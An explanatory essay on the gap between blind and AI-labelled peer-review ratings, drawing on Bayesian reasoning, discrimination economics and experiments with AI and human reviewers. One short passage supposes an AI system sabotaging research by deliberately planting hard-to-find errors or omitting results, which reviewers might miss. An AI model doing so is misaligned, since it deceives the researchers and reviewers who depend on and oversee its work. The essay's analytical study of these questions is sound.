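# Why AI-labelled research is rated lower than the same research rated blind: prejudice or evidence

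## What the gap is and what could cause it

Journals and scientific conferences use peer review to decide what to publish. Researchers who know the subject score a manuscript and advise the editors to accept or reject it. Until recently, reviewers could assume that people had done the work. AI systems now write code, run experiments and draft whole papers, and some venues have begun to ask authors how much of the work an AI did. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a machine learning conference, requires a section on AI use in every submission from 2027. Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*, examined these sections in 160 submissions and found 24 in which an AI had done research work largely on its own.

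A reviewer who reads an AI-use statement may give the paper a lower score than she would have without it. This could be unfair to good work, or it could be reasonable, since who did the work may be evidence about mistakes she can't see. There is little direct evidence on how these statements affect human reviewers. Leysen and colleagues, who ran an experiment on AI systems acting as reviewers, know of no study that tests whether an AI-use statement alone changes a human reviewer's rating. Much of the argument therefore rests on related evidence, and the argument is easy to get wrong if the terms are loosely defined.

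Provenance means who or what produced a piece of research, and how. Suppose a group of reviewers reads a paper with no information about its provenance and gives it an average of 6 out of 10. A second, comparable group reads the same file with a line stating that an AI did the work, and gives it an average of 5. The 6 is the blind rating. The 5 is a source-labelled rating, given by reviewers who were told, truly or falsely, who or what did the work (an experimenter can put an AI label on a human paper). The label gap is the blind rating minus the rating under the AI label, here one point. ICLR's scale has a 6 ("weak accept") and a 4 ("borderline reject") but no 5, so an average of 5 could mean that half of the second group gave the paper a 4 when they would have given it a 6 without the label.

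Leysen and colleagues use the term "disclosure bias" for a change in rating that the statement alone causes. Their measure is close to the label gap, but they compare each statement with one declaring that the authors used no AI, whereas a blind rating has no statement. "Label gap" is also a more useful term because "bias" suggests that the cause is prejudice, and at least six different things could produce the missing point.

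### Six explanations

Prejudice here means scoring a paper lower for reasons other than a belief about its quality. A reviewer may dislike the idea of machines doing science, or resent their effect on her profession. She would mark the paper down even if she were certain that every claim in it was true.

A reviewer with no such feelings may be right to believe that papers of this kind contain serious faults more often when an AI has produced them, and that many of these faults are hidden errors, which a reader of the manuscript alone is unlikely to find. The base rate of a fault is how often it occurs in a stated class of papers, before anyone examines a particular one. If the reviewer lowers her score because of the base rate, she applies a provenance discount, which means she treats the source as evidence of lower quality.

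The belief can also be out of date. Someone who formed her opinion of AI from the chatbots of three years ago, and has not looked since, is relying on a prior (what she believes before seeing the evidence at hand) that is stale. She reasons the same way as the well-informed reviewer but starts from a wrong estimate.

The label can also lower scores through a scrutiny effect, by making reviewers search harder for mistakes. A suspicious reviewer might spend an extra hour on the appendix and find a mistake that the blind reviewers missed. The mistake is real, but the lower score is not obviously fair, because most papers contain something to criticize and a human paper might have lost the same point under the same search.

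Some reviewers may object that nobody answers for the work. If the data turn out to be wrong, someone has to explain the error and correct or retract the paper, and an AI system is not in a position to do that. A reviewer can believe every claim in a paper and still think that a journal should not print it without a responsible author. This worry is easy to confuse with the others. Leysen and colleagues point out that their most extreme statement, which says that AI did everything, is also their only statement of AI use that doesn't say the authors take responsibility for the content. A low score under that statement could be a reaction to the extent of AI use or to the lack of a responsible author.

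The last explanation is fear of sabotage. An AI system might plant an error or leave out a result on purpose, and this fear is most natural in research on how to keep AI systems under control. A competent saboteur would put errors where reviewers won't look, whereas careless errors can fall anywhere, so a review that finds no errors is less reassuring than it would be for an honest author.

Accurate beliefs, outdated beliefs and the fear of sabotage all concern whether the claims are true. So does searching harder for flaws, as long as the flaws found affect the results. Prejudice does not concern truth, and the demand for an accountable author does not mainly concern it. This difference matters once a claim's verified correctness is known, meaning its truth or falsity as established independently of the reviewers under study. A reviewer who was worried about errors should then stop lowering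 her rating because of the AI label, but one who is prejudiced or wants an accountable author will still object to it.

### A paper that has passed review

How large a discount can honest belief produce? Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives an answer. The evidence in this case is that a paper has passed review:

chance that a passed paper is sound = (share sound × pass rate of sound papers) ÷ (share sound × pass rate of sound papers + share unsound × pass rate of unsound papers)

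Suppose that 70% of human papers and 40% of AI papers are sound, and that review passes 80% of sound papers and 40% of unsound ones, whoever wrote them. These inputs are invented. They make the arithmetic easy and are not estimates of anyone's reliability. Out of 1,000 submissions of each kind:

| | Sound | Sound and passed | Unsound and passed | Share of passed papers that are sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
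| Human papers | 700 | 560 | 120 | 560 / 680 = 0.82 |
| AI papers | 400 | 320 | 240 | 320 / 560 = 0.57 |

The reviewers in this example hold all authors to the same standard and aren't prejudiced against any of them. Still, someone who learns that a paper that passed review came from an AI should be 25 percentage points less confident in it than in a human paper that passed.

Review does not close the difference because it raises the odds of soundness by the same factor for both classes. A sound paper passes 80% of the time and an unsound one 40%, so passing doubles the odds that a paper is sound. The odds rise from 7:3 to 14:3 for human papers and from 2:3 to 4:3 for AI papers, which started lower. These pass rates measure checkability, which is how reliably a reviewer can tell a true claim from a false one with the material and time she has. If checkability were perfect, no unsound paper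 would pass and provenance would stop mattering for soundness, which is why machine-checked proofs are an instructive case.

*Misperception and Informativeness in Statistical Discrimination* (Escudé, Onuchic and colleagues, 2026) applies the same logic to wages. In its simplest example, a worker is worth either 1 or 0 to a firm, a fraction *p* of workers are worth 1, and firms believe the fraction is *q*. If firms can see nothing about individual workers, they pay everyone *q*. If they can see each worker's worth, average pay is *p*, whatever they believed beforehand. Between these extremes, a firm's belief about the group affects pay less as the firm learns more about each worker.

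Keeping *p* and *q* separate also shows how much error an outdated prior can cause. Suppose that AI systems have improved, so that 60% of their papers are now sound, but the reviewer still believes the figure is 40%. Bayes' rule with the true figure gives a passed AI paper a 0.75 probability of being sound, while she puts it at 0.57. The true figure justifies about 7 points of her 25-point discount against human work, and her outdated belief accounts for the other 18 or so. The error can also run the other way. A reviewer who thinks AI papers are as good as human ones, when only 40% are sound, shows no label gap but consistently overestimates the AI papers she reads.

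AI papers don't have to be worse on average for a discount to arise. The economists Dennis Aigner and Glen Cain pointed out in 1977 that the signals employers rely on may be less informative for one group than for another. Escudé and colleagues give the example of American college entrance tests, which predict academic ability less well for poorer students than for richer ones. Something similar could happen with papers if AI systems write up bad experiments as fluently as good ones. Suppose 70% of papers in both classes are sound, but 70% of the unsound AI papers get through review, compared with 40% of the unsound human papers. Because reviewers miss more of the unsound AI papers, an AI paper that passes is sound with a probability of 0.73, against 0.82 for a human paper.

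### Why the size of a gap does not reveal its cause

Economists faced this problem earlier, when they tried to explain why employers paid equally able workers differently. In the 1950s, Gary Becker built a theory in which people have tastes about whom they deal with. His Nobel lecture, *The Economic Way of Looking at Life* (Becker, 1992), explains that the usual models assumed employers cared only about productivity and customers only about the quality of the goods. Becker added "discrimination coefficients", which stand for the influence of race, gender and other personal characteristics on people's attitudes. One of his examples is a worker who refuses to serve under a woman even for good pay. The worker gives up that pay to indulge a taste, and beliefs about her competence need not play any part. This is taste-based discrimination, and prejudice against AI work, as defined above, is a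 form of it.

Edmund Phelps in 1972 and Kenneth Arrow in 1973 explained discrimination without assuming dislike. In Phelps's version, an employer cannot observe how productive an applicant is but knows that the applicant's group is less productive on average, and uses that average to estimate the applicant's productivity. This is called statistical discrimination, and the reviewer with the accurate belief does the same with a manuscript. In Arrow's version, as Becker describes it, the belief that a minority is less productive can make itself true, because people who expect no reward for training and education invest less in them.

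Something similar could happen in research. If reviewers mark down everything with an AI label, an author gains little by spending another week checking experiments that an AI ran, and has a good reason to keep quiet about the AI. If careful authors stop disclosing, the remaining labelled papers would be worse on average, and the reviewers would have helped make their own low opinion accurate. Nobody has shown that this happens, but the possibility is a reason to be careful about ending the discussion once the reviewers' opinion is found to be accurate.

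Phelps and Arrow both left room for a third case that economists mostly ignored. In *Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination*, Bohren, Haggag and colleagues (2019) distinguish accurate from inaccurate statistical discrimination. In both cases an evaluator judges the individual by the group's average, but in the inaccurate case she has the average wrong. The stale prior is a mistaken belief of this kind. They reviewed the articles on discrimination published in ten journals between 1990 and 2018. About 62% discussed whether taste or statistics lay behind the discrimination, and fewer than 7% allowed for mistaken beliefs in their analysis.

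The neglect matters because reviewers can give the same rating for very different reasons. If the blind reviewers of the paper rated 6 and 5 took it for human work, and any reviewer takes off one point for every 25 percentage points of confidence she loses, then four different reviewers who see the AI label could each give it a 5. The first believes the figures in the table, has nothing against AI, and takes off one point for lost confidence. The second thinks AI papers are exactly as reliable as human ones but takes off one point because she dislikes them. The third loses half as much confidence as the first and takes off another half point out of dislike. The fourth adds 0.6 points because she likes AI, but thinks AI papers are so unreliable that she takes off 1.6.

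Bohren and colleagues call the set of all such combinations an isodiscrimination curve, by analogy with indifference curves in economics. A label experiment can show which curve the reviewers are on, and so can rule out the case in which the label has no effect, but it cannot show where on the curve they are. The same limit applies to the well-known experiments in which researchers send employers identical CVs under different names, which have the same design.

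Knowing how good the papers really are isn't enough to tell whether prejudice causes the gap. Bohren and colleagues demonstrated this with a small hiring market. Some participants answered a set of questions. Others, acting as employers, saw 20 profiles that listed country, gender, age and trivia but no test results, and named the highest wage they would pay each person. They offered Americans less than Indians, although the two groups had done equally well. By the usual reasoning, the employers must have disliked Americans. But when the researchers asked the employers what they had expected, they said they had expected the Americans to do much worse, and this mistake explained most of the gap. If anything, the remaining preference went slightly against the Indians.

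The result for women could mislead in the other direction. Women scored lower than men in this task and employers offered them less, but the difference in offers was smaller than the difference in scores. Someone who assumed that the employers were well informed would conclude that they were prejudiced against men, when in fact the employers had underestimated the difference in scores.

An audit of AI papers' reliability would also fail to show whether the gap comes from prejudice or evidence. If AI papers proved as reliable as human papers, reviewers who mark them down could be prejudiced or could be relying on outdated evidence. If AI papers proved less reliable, prejudice could still explain part of the gap. Distinguishing between these explanations requires more information, such as what the reviewers believed about AI papers.

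The reasoning about what causes wage gaps also applies here, but the parallel has limits. Workers do not choose their sex or country of birth, while authors choose to use an AI and can describe how they supervised it. Underpaying a person also wrongs her in a way that underrating a manuscript does not, although a manuscript usually has people behind it who have something to lose.

### Right for the class, wrong for the paper

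Of the 560 AI papers that passed review in the example, 320 are sound. A reviewer who gives each paper a 0.57 probability of being sound is right about the group, but too harsh on the 320 sound papers and too generous to the other 240. An author whose paper is sound can fairly complain that nothing in it justified the lower rating.

Leysen and colleagues, who make this complaint, grant that a reviewer may have reason to doubt experiments that an AI planned and ran. But they consider it a bias against certain uses of AI to lower the rating for the disclosure alone, without looking at the code or the data. They think a reviewer who has doubts should go back and check the work. They ask whether anyone should rate a paper lower because a master's student collected the data instead of the principal investigator.

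The advice to look again is sound when another look can settle the question, but often it can't. A reviewer with a PDF and an afternoon won't rerun the experiments, and she still has to give a score when she stops checking. The student example is harder to answer. If student data were wrong more often in ways that readers couldn't detect, Bayes' rule would support a discount there too, yet most people would probably still feel that it was improper. That suggests the disagreement is about what a score is for. Who did the work is irrelevant if the score grades the manuscript, but if it estimates whether the findings will hold up, leaving out relevant evidence makes the estimate worse.

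In the example, an estimate's error is the square of its distance from the truth, with a sound paper counted as 1 and an unsound one as 0. Over the AI papers that passed, a reviewer who uses the label and estimates 0.57 has an average error of 0.24. A reviewer who ignores the label and estimates 0.82, as if humans had written the papers, has an average error of 0.31. If the share of sound AI papers rises to 60% but the first reviewer keeps her old belief, her average error is 0.22, against 0.19 for the reviewer who ignores the label. A reviewer whose belief is far enough out of date would therefore do better to ignore the label.

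Blind reviewers have to assume something about where papers come from, and the label gap depends partly on what they assume. So we can't treat the blind rating as correct and the gap as the size of the mistake. On these figures, if half of the submissions are AI papers and the reviewers know it, the right estimate for a passed paper of unknown origin is 0.71, which is 14 points too high for the average AI paper and 11 points too low for the average human one. Learning that the paper came from an AI would then lower a reviewer's confidence by 14 points. If she had assumed a human author, it would have fallen by 25.

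Reviews are also noisy, with or without labels. Leysen and colleagues cite an experiment at the machine learning conference NeurIPS in 2021, in which two independent committees reviewed the same 882 submissions. Of the papers that one committee accepted, the other rejected about half. A single paper that gets a 6 from one group and a 5 from another is therefore weak evidence of a label gap. An experiment needs many papers and many reviewers to show that a gap exists before it can investigate the cause.

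## Identical papers with different statements of AI use

Leysen and colleagues ran an experiment on that scale in October and November 2026, with AI systems as the reviewers. They took 150 papers submitted to ICLR 2027 and replaced the body of each paper's AI-use section with statements of their own, changing nothing else in the file. Six AI reviewers filled in a shortened conference review form twice for each version of a paper they received, producing 23,652 reviews. Each comparison is between two copies of the same paper, so a difference in ratings larger than the noise of re-reviewing must come from the statement.

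The statements describe six levels of AI use. The four in the middle closely follow real ones from the submissions:

| Level | What the AI did | What the authors did |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | "No generative AI tools were used in this work" | Not mentioned |
| Writing | Helped "solely for grammar checking and polishing the writing" | Take responsibility for the content |
| Code | Wrote and refactored the experimental code, edited the manuscript | Supplied the ideas and the design, reviewed and ran all the code, take responsibility |
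| Research help | Gave feedback on the method and design, implemented methods, helped "analyze and interpret the results", edited the manuscript | "Reviewed and verified all AI-assisted work", take responsibility |
| Agent | Worked "as a research agent" that "planned and ran the experiments", analysed the results, drafted the text and figures | Reviewed each step, take responsibility |
| AI author | Developed the ideas, wrote the code, ran the experiments, analysed the results, wrote the text | Not mentioned |

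Three more versions of the Agent statement name ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini as the tool. The No AI statement is the baseline, although none of the 160 real statements in the sample reported using no AI.

One of the reviewers, Jev, is a "decision model" from TypeSafe AI that returns a probability for each possible answer on the form and writes no text. The other five are language models: Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 from Anthropic, and Gemini 3.8 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 4 Argon from Google. In one setting these five gave only their scores, and in the other they first wrote a review with strengths, weaknesses and questions for the authors. Sonnet and Argon rated the papers under only four of the statements, to keep costs down.

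### Which statements lowered the ratings

Statements that an AI had given ordinary help made no statistically significant difference to ratings. On a scale from 0 to 10, average ratings under the Writing, Code and Research help statements were between 0.07 points lower and 0.13 points higher than under No AI. A small penalty could still exist, but the confidence intervals rule out one larger than about 0.2 points.

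The last two statements did lower ratings. The table gives the average change from No AI, using the single most likely rating for Jev:

| Reviewer | Agent, scores only | Agent, after a review | AI author, scores only | AI author, after a review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | −0.11 | – | −2.42 | – |
| Haiku | −0.13 | −0.04 | −0.45 | −0.22 |
| Sonnet | −0.19 | −0.13 | −0.37 | −0.27 |
| Flash | −0.14 | −0.03 | −4.12 | −0.51 |
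| Pro | −0.09 | +0.03 | −0.42 | −0.47 |
| Argon | −0.48 | −0.32 | −0.52 | −0.43 |

Every change in the AI author columns is significant, but only those for Jev, Sonnet and Argon are significant in the Agent columns. The average changes are small because most papers kept their rating. Neighbouring levels on ICLR's scale are two points apart, so an average fall of 0.19 is equivalent to about one paper in ten dropping one level. With scores only, Sonnet lowered its ratings of 20 papers and raised 2, and Argon lowered 44 and raised 8.

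The name of the tool also mattered to some reviewers. Jev's expected rating, a finer score made by averaging its answers, fell by 0.73 points when the stated agent was ChatGPT but by only about 0.3 when it was Claude or Gemini. The name ChatGPT has covered many systems since 2022, so a reviewer could be judging a new version by the failures of old ones, but the experiment doesn't test for this.

In the AI author version, unlike the Agent version, the AI also has the ideas, no human checks its work, and the sentence on responsibility is missing. The missing sentence may account for some of the extra penalty, but it can't explain the Agent penalty, because the Agent statement includes it.

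The Agent statement is also blunter than most real ones. Authors tend to write that an AI "assisted" with experiments or "helped" run them, which could describe almost any share of the work. Leysen and colleagues tested only one wording per level, so they can't tell which words the reviewers reacted to, or whether a vaguer description of the same work would also have lowered the ratings.

### From lower ratings to rejected papers

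A lower rating hurts an author only if it changes the decision. To see how often it would, Leysen and colleagues simulated a conference in which a single AI reviewer accepts the best-rated 27.4% of papers, ICLR's acceptance rate in 2026. They first ranked all papers by one review each, with the No AI statement on every paper. Then they switched one accepted paper at a time to the Agent statement and left the others unchanged. The conference rejected the switched paper if its new rating fell below that of the best rejected paper.

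Some accepted papers would be rejected on a second review even if nothing in them changed, so the simulation also judges each one by its second No AI review and counts only the rejections beyond the ones this produces. With scores only, the Agent statement raised the rejection rate of accepted papers by 18 percentage points for Sonnet, 16 for Argon and 13 for Jev. After a written review, the increase was 10 points for Sonnet, which was no longer significant, and 8 for Argon. For Haiku, Flash and Pro it was at most 4 points, which could be chance. The estimates are rough (the interval for Sonnet's 18 runs from 7 to 33), but a change of a fifth of a point in the average rating can evidently get about one in six accepted papers rejected.

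With Jev, the effect on acceptance depends heavily on how a conference uses the scores. Jev's most likely rating can take only six values, and a small shift in its probabilities usually leaves that rating unchanged. Its expected rating took 111 different values across the papers, and many accepted papers were just above the cut-off. The Agent statement lowered the expected rating of 144 of the 150 papers, by 0.44 points on average. Using the same reviews, a conference that ranked papers by expected rating would have rejected 77 percentage points more of its accepted papers, compared with 13 if it used the most likely rating.

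The simulation covers a lone author who discloses using an agent while everyone else reports no AI. If all authors made the same disclosure and lost the same number of points, the ranking would not change. Real conferences also combine several reviews and leave the decision to a senior reviewer, so these percentages shouldn't be read as forecasts for ICLR.

### Is a discount without checking a bias?

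Leysen and colleagues think the lower ratings are prejudice, though they raise the objection that a reviewer may have reason to doubt experiments that an AI ran.

The Bayes example from the previous section gives some support to both sides. The reviewer there was right to trust an AI paper less than a human one even after both had passed review, so rating one of two identical files lower is not necessarily a mistake. Leysen and colleagues wrote the statements themselves, so they knew that the statements carried no information about these 150 papers, but their reviewers could not have known this. In ordinary reviewing, an honest statement does carry information if agents' papers really are wrong more often.

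The objection needs evidence that this condition holds. Suppose, as before, that a reviewer takes off one point for every 25 percentage points of confidence she loses. Argon's fall of 0.48 points then amounts to 12 percentage points. With the pass rates of the example, a discount of that size would be correct if 54% of papers by research agents were sound, compared with 70% of human papers. Sonnet's fall of 0.19 would be correct at 63%. Leysen and colleagues didn't measure how often such papers are wrong or ask the reviewers what they believed. The Agent penalty could be accurate, out of date, or unrelated to any belief about errors, so the results don't establish whether it is a bias or justified.

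The Agent penalty was smaller after a written review for all five language models, and the AI author penalty was smaller for four of them. Bayes' rule predicts this if writing the review helps a model judge the paper itself, because the base rate then counts for less. If the reviewer now passes only 20% of unsound papers instead of 40%, and still passes 80% of sound ones, the correct discount for agents' papers falls from 12 percentage points to 8. At the same exchange rate, that is 0.32 points, which was Argon's actual penalty after a review. The match is a coincidence, because the example's numbers are invented.

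A more mundane explanation also fits: a striking sentence may carry more weight when a model scores a paper straight away than after it has written a page about the method. Flash's AI author penalty fell from 4.12 points to 0.51 when it wrote a review first, although it had the same PDF both times. Writing one review is unlikely to have given it that much new information about the paper, so the first score looks more like a quick reaction than an estimate.

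If the label had made the reviewers search harder for flaws (the scrutiny effect), the penalty should have been larger in the setting where they wrote a list of weaknesses, since they could report those flaws there. It was larger only for Pro under the AI author statement, by 0.05 points. But the language models ran at low reasoning effort, and most of them did no measurable reasoning before they wrote, so they weren't searching hard under any label.

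### Human readers of scientific abstracts

All of this evidence concerns AI reviewers. There is no equivalent experiment with human reviewers of full papers, and the closest experiments with scientific text use abstracts.

In *LLM or Human?* (2026), Akpinar, Avula and colleagues recruited 69 readers with machine learning experience, most of whom held or were working towards a doctorate. The readers saw abstracts of papers from 2019 to 2022, before ChatGPT existed. Each abstract came in three versions: the original, the original edited by a small language model (Llama 3.1 8B), and one that the model had written from the full paper. About half of the readers knew which version they had. The others had to guess, and were right 35 times out of 98, about the rate expected by chance.

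Readers who knew the source gave all three versions higher average ratings for trust, clarity, comprehensiveness, engagement and conciseness, which appears to be the opposite of a label gap. But the difference in trust was larger for the human abstracts. On a scale from −2 to 2, average trust in the human abstracts was 0.38 among the guessers and 0.78 among those who knew, while for the fully AI-written abstracts it was 0.51 and 0.54. The guessers therefore trusted the AI-written abstracts slightly more than the human ones, and the informed readers trusted them less. None of these contrasts is firm, because there were only 69 readers and Akpinar and colleagues report tests of whether each average differs from zero, not whether the two groups differ from each other.

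The readers who had to guess weren't blind in the usual sense either, because Akpinar and colleagues asked them how likely it was that an AI had been involved, which encourages readers to look for signs of one. The researchers compare them to detectives, because their comments often focused on odd phrases and suspicious mistakes, while readers who had been told wrote more about missing numbers and weak evidence. The higher ratings under disclosure may therefore show only that people dislike not knowing whether an AI was involved.

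The guesses provide little evidence about prejudice. Readers gave good ratings for engagement and conciseness to the abstracts they believed a person had written, but as Akpinar and colleagues point out, they may have believed this because they enjoyed the abstracts.

In *Accepted with Minor Revisions*, Hazra, Majumder and colleagues (2026) did keep their reviewers blind. They asked 297 people to edit abstracts of 45 computer science papers from 2024 until they were fit to submit to an imaginary conference. Some people started from the published abstract and others from a version by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, and about half of each group knew the source. Then 159 reviewers compared the edited abstracts with the published ones, and each comparison was decided by a majority of three reviewers.

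The reviewers accepted 73.0% of the abstracts with a human starting point when the editor didn't know the source, and 73.6% when the editor did. For abstracts that began with GPT-4o, the figures were 70.6% and 77.3%. None of these differences was significant. Only the editors knew the source, so the rise for GPT-4o abstracts, if it is real, comes from how they edited and not from reviewers rewarding disclosure. Hazra and colleagues hid the source from reviewers so that opinions about AI-written abstracts would not affect the decisions. Their study therefore has only blind ratings, with no source-labelled ratings to compare them with.

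Neither experiment can therefore measure the label gap for full papers. Akpinar and colleagues used labels without a properly blind group, and Hazra and colleagues never showed their blind reviewers any labels. A better design would still have left a problem, because in both cases the label concerned only the abstract. People had done the research, and it had passed peer review. Learning that Llama wrote the abstract gives a reader little reason to doubt the experiments, but learning that an AI ran them might give her a strong one.

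Leysen and colleagues mention a 2026 study of real peer review by Sharma, Joachims and Dean, which found that human reviewers gave lower ratings to weak papers that contained detectable AI text, but not to strong ones. Those reviewers were rating papers that differed in many ways, not identical papers with different labels.

### Stories, where there is little to get wrong

Researchers can use fiction to study the effect of an AI label with little interference from concerns about hidden errors. A short story has no data that might be faulty and no findings that might fail to replicate, so those concerns can't explain why a reader likes it less when told an AI wrote it.

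In *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* (2026), Raj, Berg and Seamans report 16 experiments of this kind with 27,491 participants. People gave lower ratings to creative writing when they believed an AI had written it or helped a person write it. The average drop was 6.2%, according to *Lit bots beware*, a University of Michigan news article about the work. The researchers tried several ways to remove the penalty, with little success. In one experiment, some participants first read an article about the impressive abilities of AI systems, but their penalty was not reliably smaller. If the cause were an outdated belief that AI writes badly, one would expect such an article to help a little, though a single article may not change anyone's mind.

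Todasco and Cesare (2026), in *Know Your Author*, found no reliable penalty for the AI label. Each of their 254 participants read one of two very short stories written by Claude, presented with a human author's name, Claude's name or no name. On a scale from 1 to 7, the average ratings were 4.72 with the human name, 4.52 with Claude's name and 4.37 with no name. This doesn't contradict the larger study, because the drop from the human name to Claude's is about 4%, not far from 6.2%, and Todasco and Cesare say their sample was too small to detect an effect of that size.

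The effect of an AI label depends on the baseline. The stories scored 0.20 points lower with the AI name than with the human name, and 0.15 points higher than with no name, which is the comparison that defines the label gap. Neither difference is reliable, but an experiment on research that included only human and AI labels could find a penalty where one with a blind group would find none.

In the same experiment, responses also varied with participants' attitudes to AI. Those who disliked AI were less willing to recommend a story under Claude's name than under the human name, but those who liked AI were not. The label also changed how much work participants thought had gone into the story. They guessed about 148 minutes for the human author and about 6 for the AI, and within each group, those who imagined more work tended to enjoy the story more.

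These studies make it plausible that an AI label lowers ratings for reasons unrelated to factual error. It is less clear whether that counts as prejudice. In the experiments by Raj and colleagues, the penalty was associated with a feeling that the writing was less authentic. A reader may want a story about grief to come from someone who has grieved, and could consider that part of the story's quality. Hardly any readers of a paper on image classification are looking for sincere personal expression, so this part of the penalty should be weaker in research.

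Other parts of the prejudice could be stronger among reviewers. An online participant who rates a poem for a dollar or two has little at stake, while a reviewer may be judging work that competes with her own for places at a conference, or that makes her skills worth less. The fiction studies are a good reason to take prejudice seriously as one cause of the lower ratings for AI-labelled research, but they can't show how large its effect is.

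### What readers think the label means

Readers may also assume that AI did more of the work than it did. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) reports two experiments, the first in 2023, with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. Labelling a news headline as AI-generated made people rate it as less accurate and made them less willing to share it, even when the headline was true or a human had written it. The effect was small, at 2.7 percentage points, compared with 9.3 for labelling a headline as false.

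In the second experiment, some participants read one of three definitions of "AI-generated". In the weak definition, the AI had only improved the clarity and style of the text; in the medium one, it had written a first draft; and in the strong one, it had chosen the topic and written the whole article. The label lowered ratings only among participants who read the strong definition and those who read no definition, who apparently assumed the strong one.

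That was an early result, and people's assumptions may have changed since. Later results are mixed. In *Penalizing Transparency?*, Cheong, Guo and colleagues (2025) showed 1,970 people the same human-written news article, with or without a line saying that AI tools had assisted. Even this mild wording lowered ratings, though by less than 0.15 points on a 7-point scale. But in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, an experiment with 1,601 Americans, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) found that labelled messages were as persuasive as unlabelled ones.

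Studies should specify what the AI did. A reviewer who takes "AI-generated" to mean that nobody supervised the work will apply the base rate for unsupervised papers. Her belief about those papers may be accurate, but she will still rate a paper too low if its authors checked every step. In an experiment with a vague label, this misunderstanding would look like prejudice or a stale prior. Jev's most likely rating fell by 0.03 points when AI had helped with the research and by 2.42 when AI had done all of it, yet a conference that asked authors only whether they had used AI would give both papers the same label.

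## Author names in human peer review

The author's name is an older kind of label in peer review. A reviewer who sees a famous name may go easy on the paper out of deference, or may reasonably take the author's earlier work as evidence that this paper is sound too. Researchers have tested how names affect human reviewers of full papers, but they have not yet tested AI-use statements in the same way.

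Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin describe a notorious early experiment in *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017* (2017). Peters and Ceci took twelve papers that prestigious journals had already published, replaced the authors' names with invented ones from obscure institutions, and sent the papers back to the same journals. Editors or reviewers recognised three. The journals reviewed the other nine and rejected eight, often for serious flaws in method. Without a comparison group of papers resubmitted under the original names, the experiment can't show whether prejudice against unknown authors caused the rejections. Reviewers disagree so much that a second set might have rejected many of these papers anyway.

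### The WSDM experiment

Tomkins and colleagues compared single-blind review, in which reviewers know who the authors are but authors don't know who the reviewers are, with double-blind review, in which neither side knows. They ran the experiment at the 2017 meeting of WSDM, a conference on web search and data mining that had always used single-blind review. They split 242 reviewers at random into two halves. The papers themselves carried no names, and only one half saw the authors' names and affiliations in the reviewing system. Each of the 500 papers went to two reviewers from each half.

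The researchers combined the two blind reviewers' opinions into a quality score for each paper. They then tested whether facts about the authors helped to predict a favourable verdict from the reviewers who saw names, over and above that score. The results are odds multipliers, so the last column of this table converts them for a paper that would otherwise have a 30% chance of a favourable verdict:

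| Authors include | Papers | Odds multiplier | A 30% chance becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A famous researcher | 81 | 1.63 | 41% |
| Someone from a top-50 university | 135 | 1.58 | 40% |
| Someone from Google, Microsoft, Yahoo! or Facebook | 90 | 2.10 | 47% |
| A woman | 219 | 0.78 (not significant) | 25% |

The two halves gave similar scores on average, so the names seem to have shifted support from some papers to others without making reviewers more generous overall.

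We can't tell from the experiment which half judged the papers better, because its only measure of quality is the opinion of the blind reviewers. If people at top companies write better papers, in ways that two readers can easily miss, then reviewers who knew this and used it would rightly depart from the blind scores in the way the table shows. Tomkins and colleagues accept that prior information may have helped the reviewers who saw authors' names to judge better overall, while disadvantaging equally good papers from less famous places.

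Researchers sometimes compare the written reviews instead. *Peer reviewers' willingness to review, their recommendations and quality of reviews* reports that reviews for the Finnish Medical Journal improved after the journal stopped showing reviewers the authors' names. But a thorough review can still reach the wrong verdict.

The WSDM reviewers may even have ignored the names. Suppose that 80 out of 100 papers by famous authors are good, compared with 40 out of 100 by other authors, and that any reviewer judges a paper correctly 75% of the time without looking at the name. A blind reviewer will approve 65 of the famous authors' papers, of which 60 are good, and 45 of the others, of which 30 are good. If a second reviewer reads only these approved papers and also ignores the names, she will approve 71% of the famous authors' papers and 58% of the others. The rates differ because the first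 rating was noisy, and an author's fame carries information about quality that the rating missed. But because all of these papers had the same blind rating, she will seem to favour fame.

Stelmakh, Shah and Singh (2019) showed in *On Testing for Biases in Peer Review* that the WSDM analysis can report a bias where none exists. This should happen at most 5% of the time, but under plausible conditions it can happen half the time or more. Their simulations of noisy ratings assumed a correlation of 0.6 between two blind reviewers of the same paper, and at WSDM the correlation was only 0.38.

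How reviewers chose papers is a further problem. WSDM reviewers bid for the papers they wanted to review, and those who saw names bid for 22% fewer and favoured papers from top universities and companies. The same paper may therefore have drawn different sorts of reviewer in the two groups. Stelmakh and colleagues don't claim that the WSDM finding is false, and the conference switched to double-blind review the following year.

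### One manuscript under two true names

*Nobel and novice* (Huber, Inoua and colleagues, 2022) avoided these problems by using a single manuscript. It was a finance paper by Vernon Smith, who won the 2002 Nobel prize in economics, and Sabiou Inoua, a research associate at the same institute. Smith had about 54,000 citations and Inoua had 42. The *Journal of Behavioral and Experimental Finance* invited 3,299 researchers to review the paper and received 534 reports. Reviewers saw only Smith's name, only Inoua's, or no name. Smith, Inoua and the editor who handled the paper also co-wrote the study.

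The cleanest comparison uses the 313 reviewers whose invitations mentioned no author, so that the name could not affect their decision to take part:

| Name on the manuscript | Reports | Reject | Accept or minor revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smith | 102 | 22.6% | 58.8% |
| None | 110 | 48.2% | 23.6% |
| Inoua | 101 | 65.4% | 9.9% |

The reviewers all read the same text, so a noisy measure of quality can't explain these differences. The researchers also think personal loyalty is an unlikely explanation, since few reviewers would have known Smith and he would never learn who wrote each report.

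The experiment can't show whether any of the three groups was right, because nobody knows the manuscript's real quality. Both researchers named to reviewers really did write the paper, yet their names shifted reviewers' judgments of it in opposite directions. Papers by Nobel laureates may well be better on average, and papers by researchers with 42 citations may be worse, but a single paper can't show whether either belief is accurate in general.

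Reviewers who saw Smith's name gave higher marks on all six questions on the review form, including whether the figures and tables were appropriate. His record might be evidence of things a reader can't check, such as how carefully he handled the data, but it is much weaker evidence about a figure she can see for herself. Huber and colleagues compare the pattern to the halo effect, in which a good first impression improves judgments of everything else. That seems plausible to me for ratings of this kind, although reviewers may also have filled in the form to match a verdict they had already reached.

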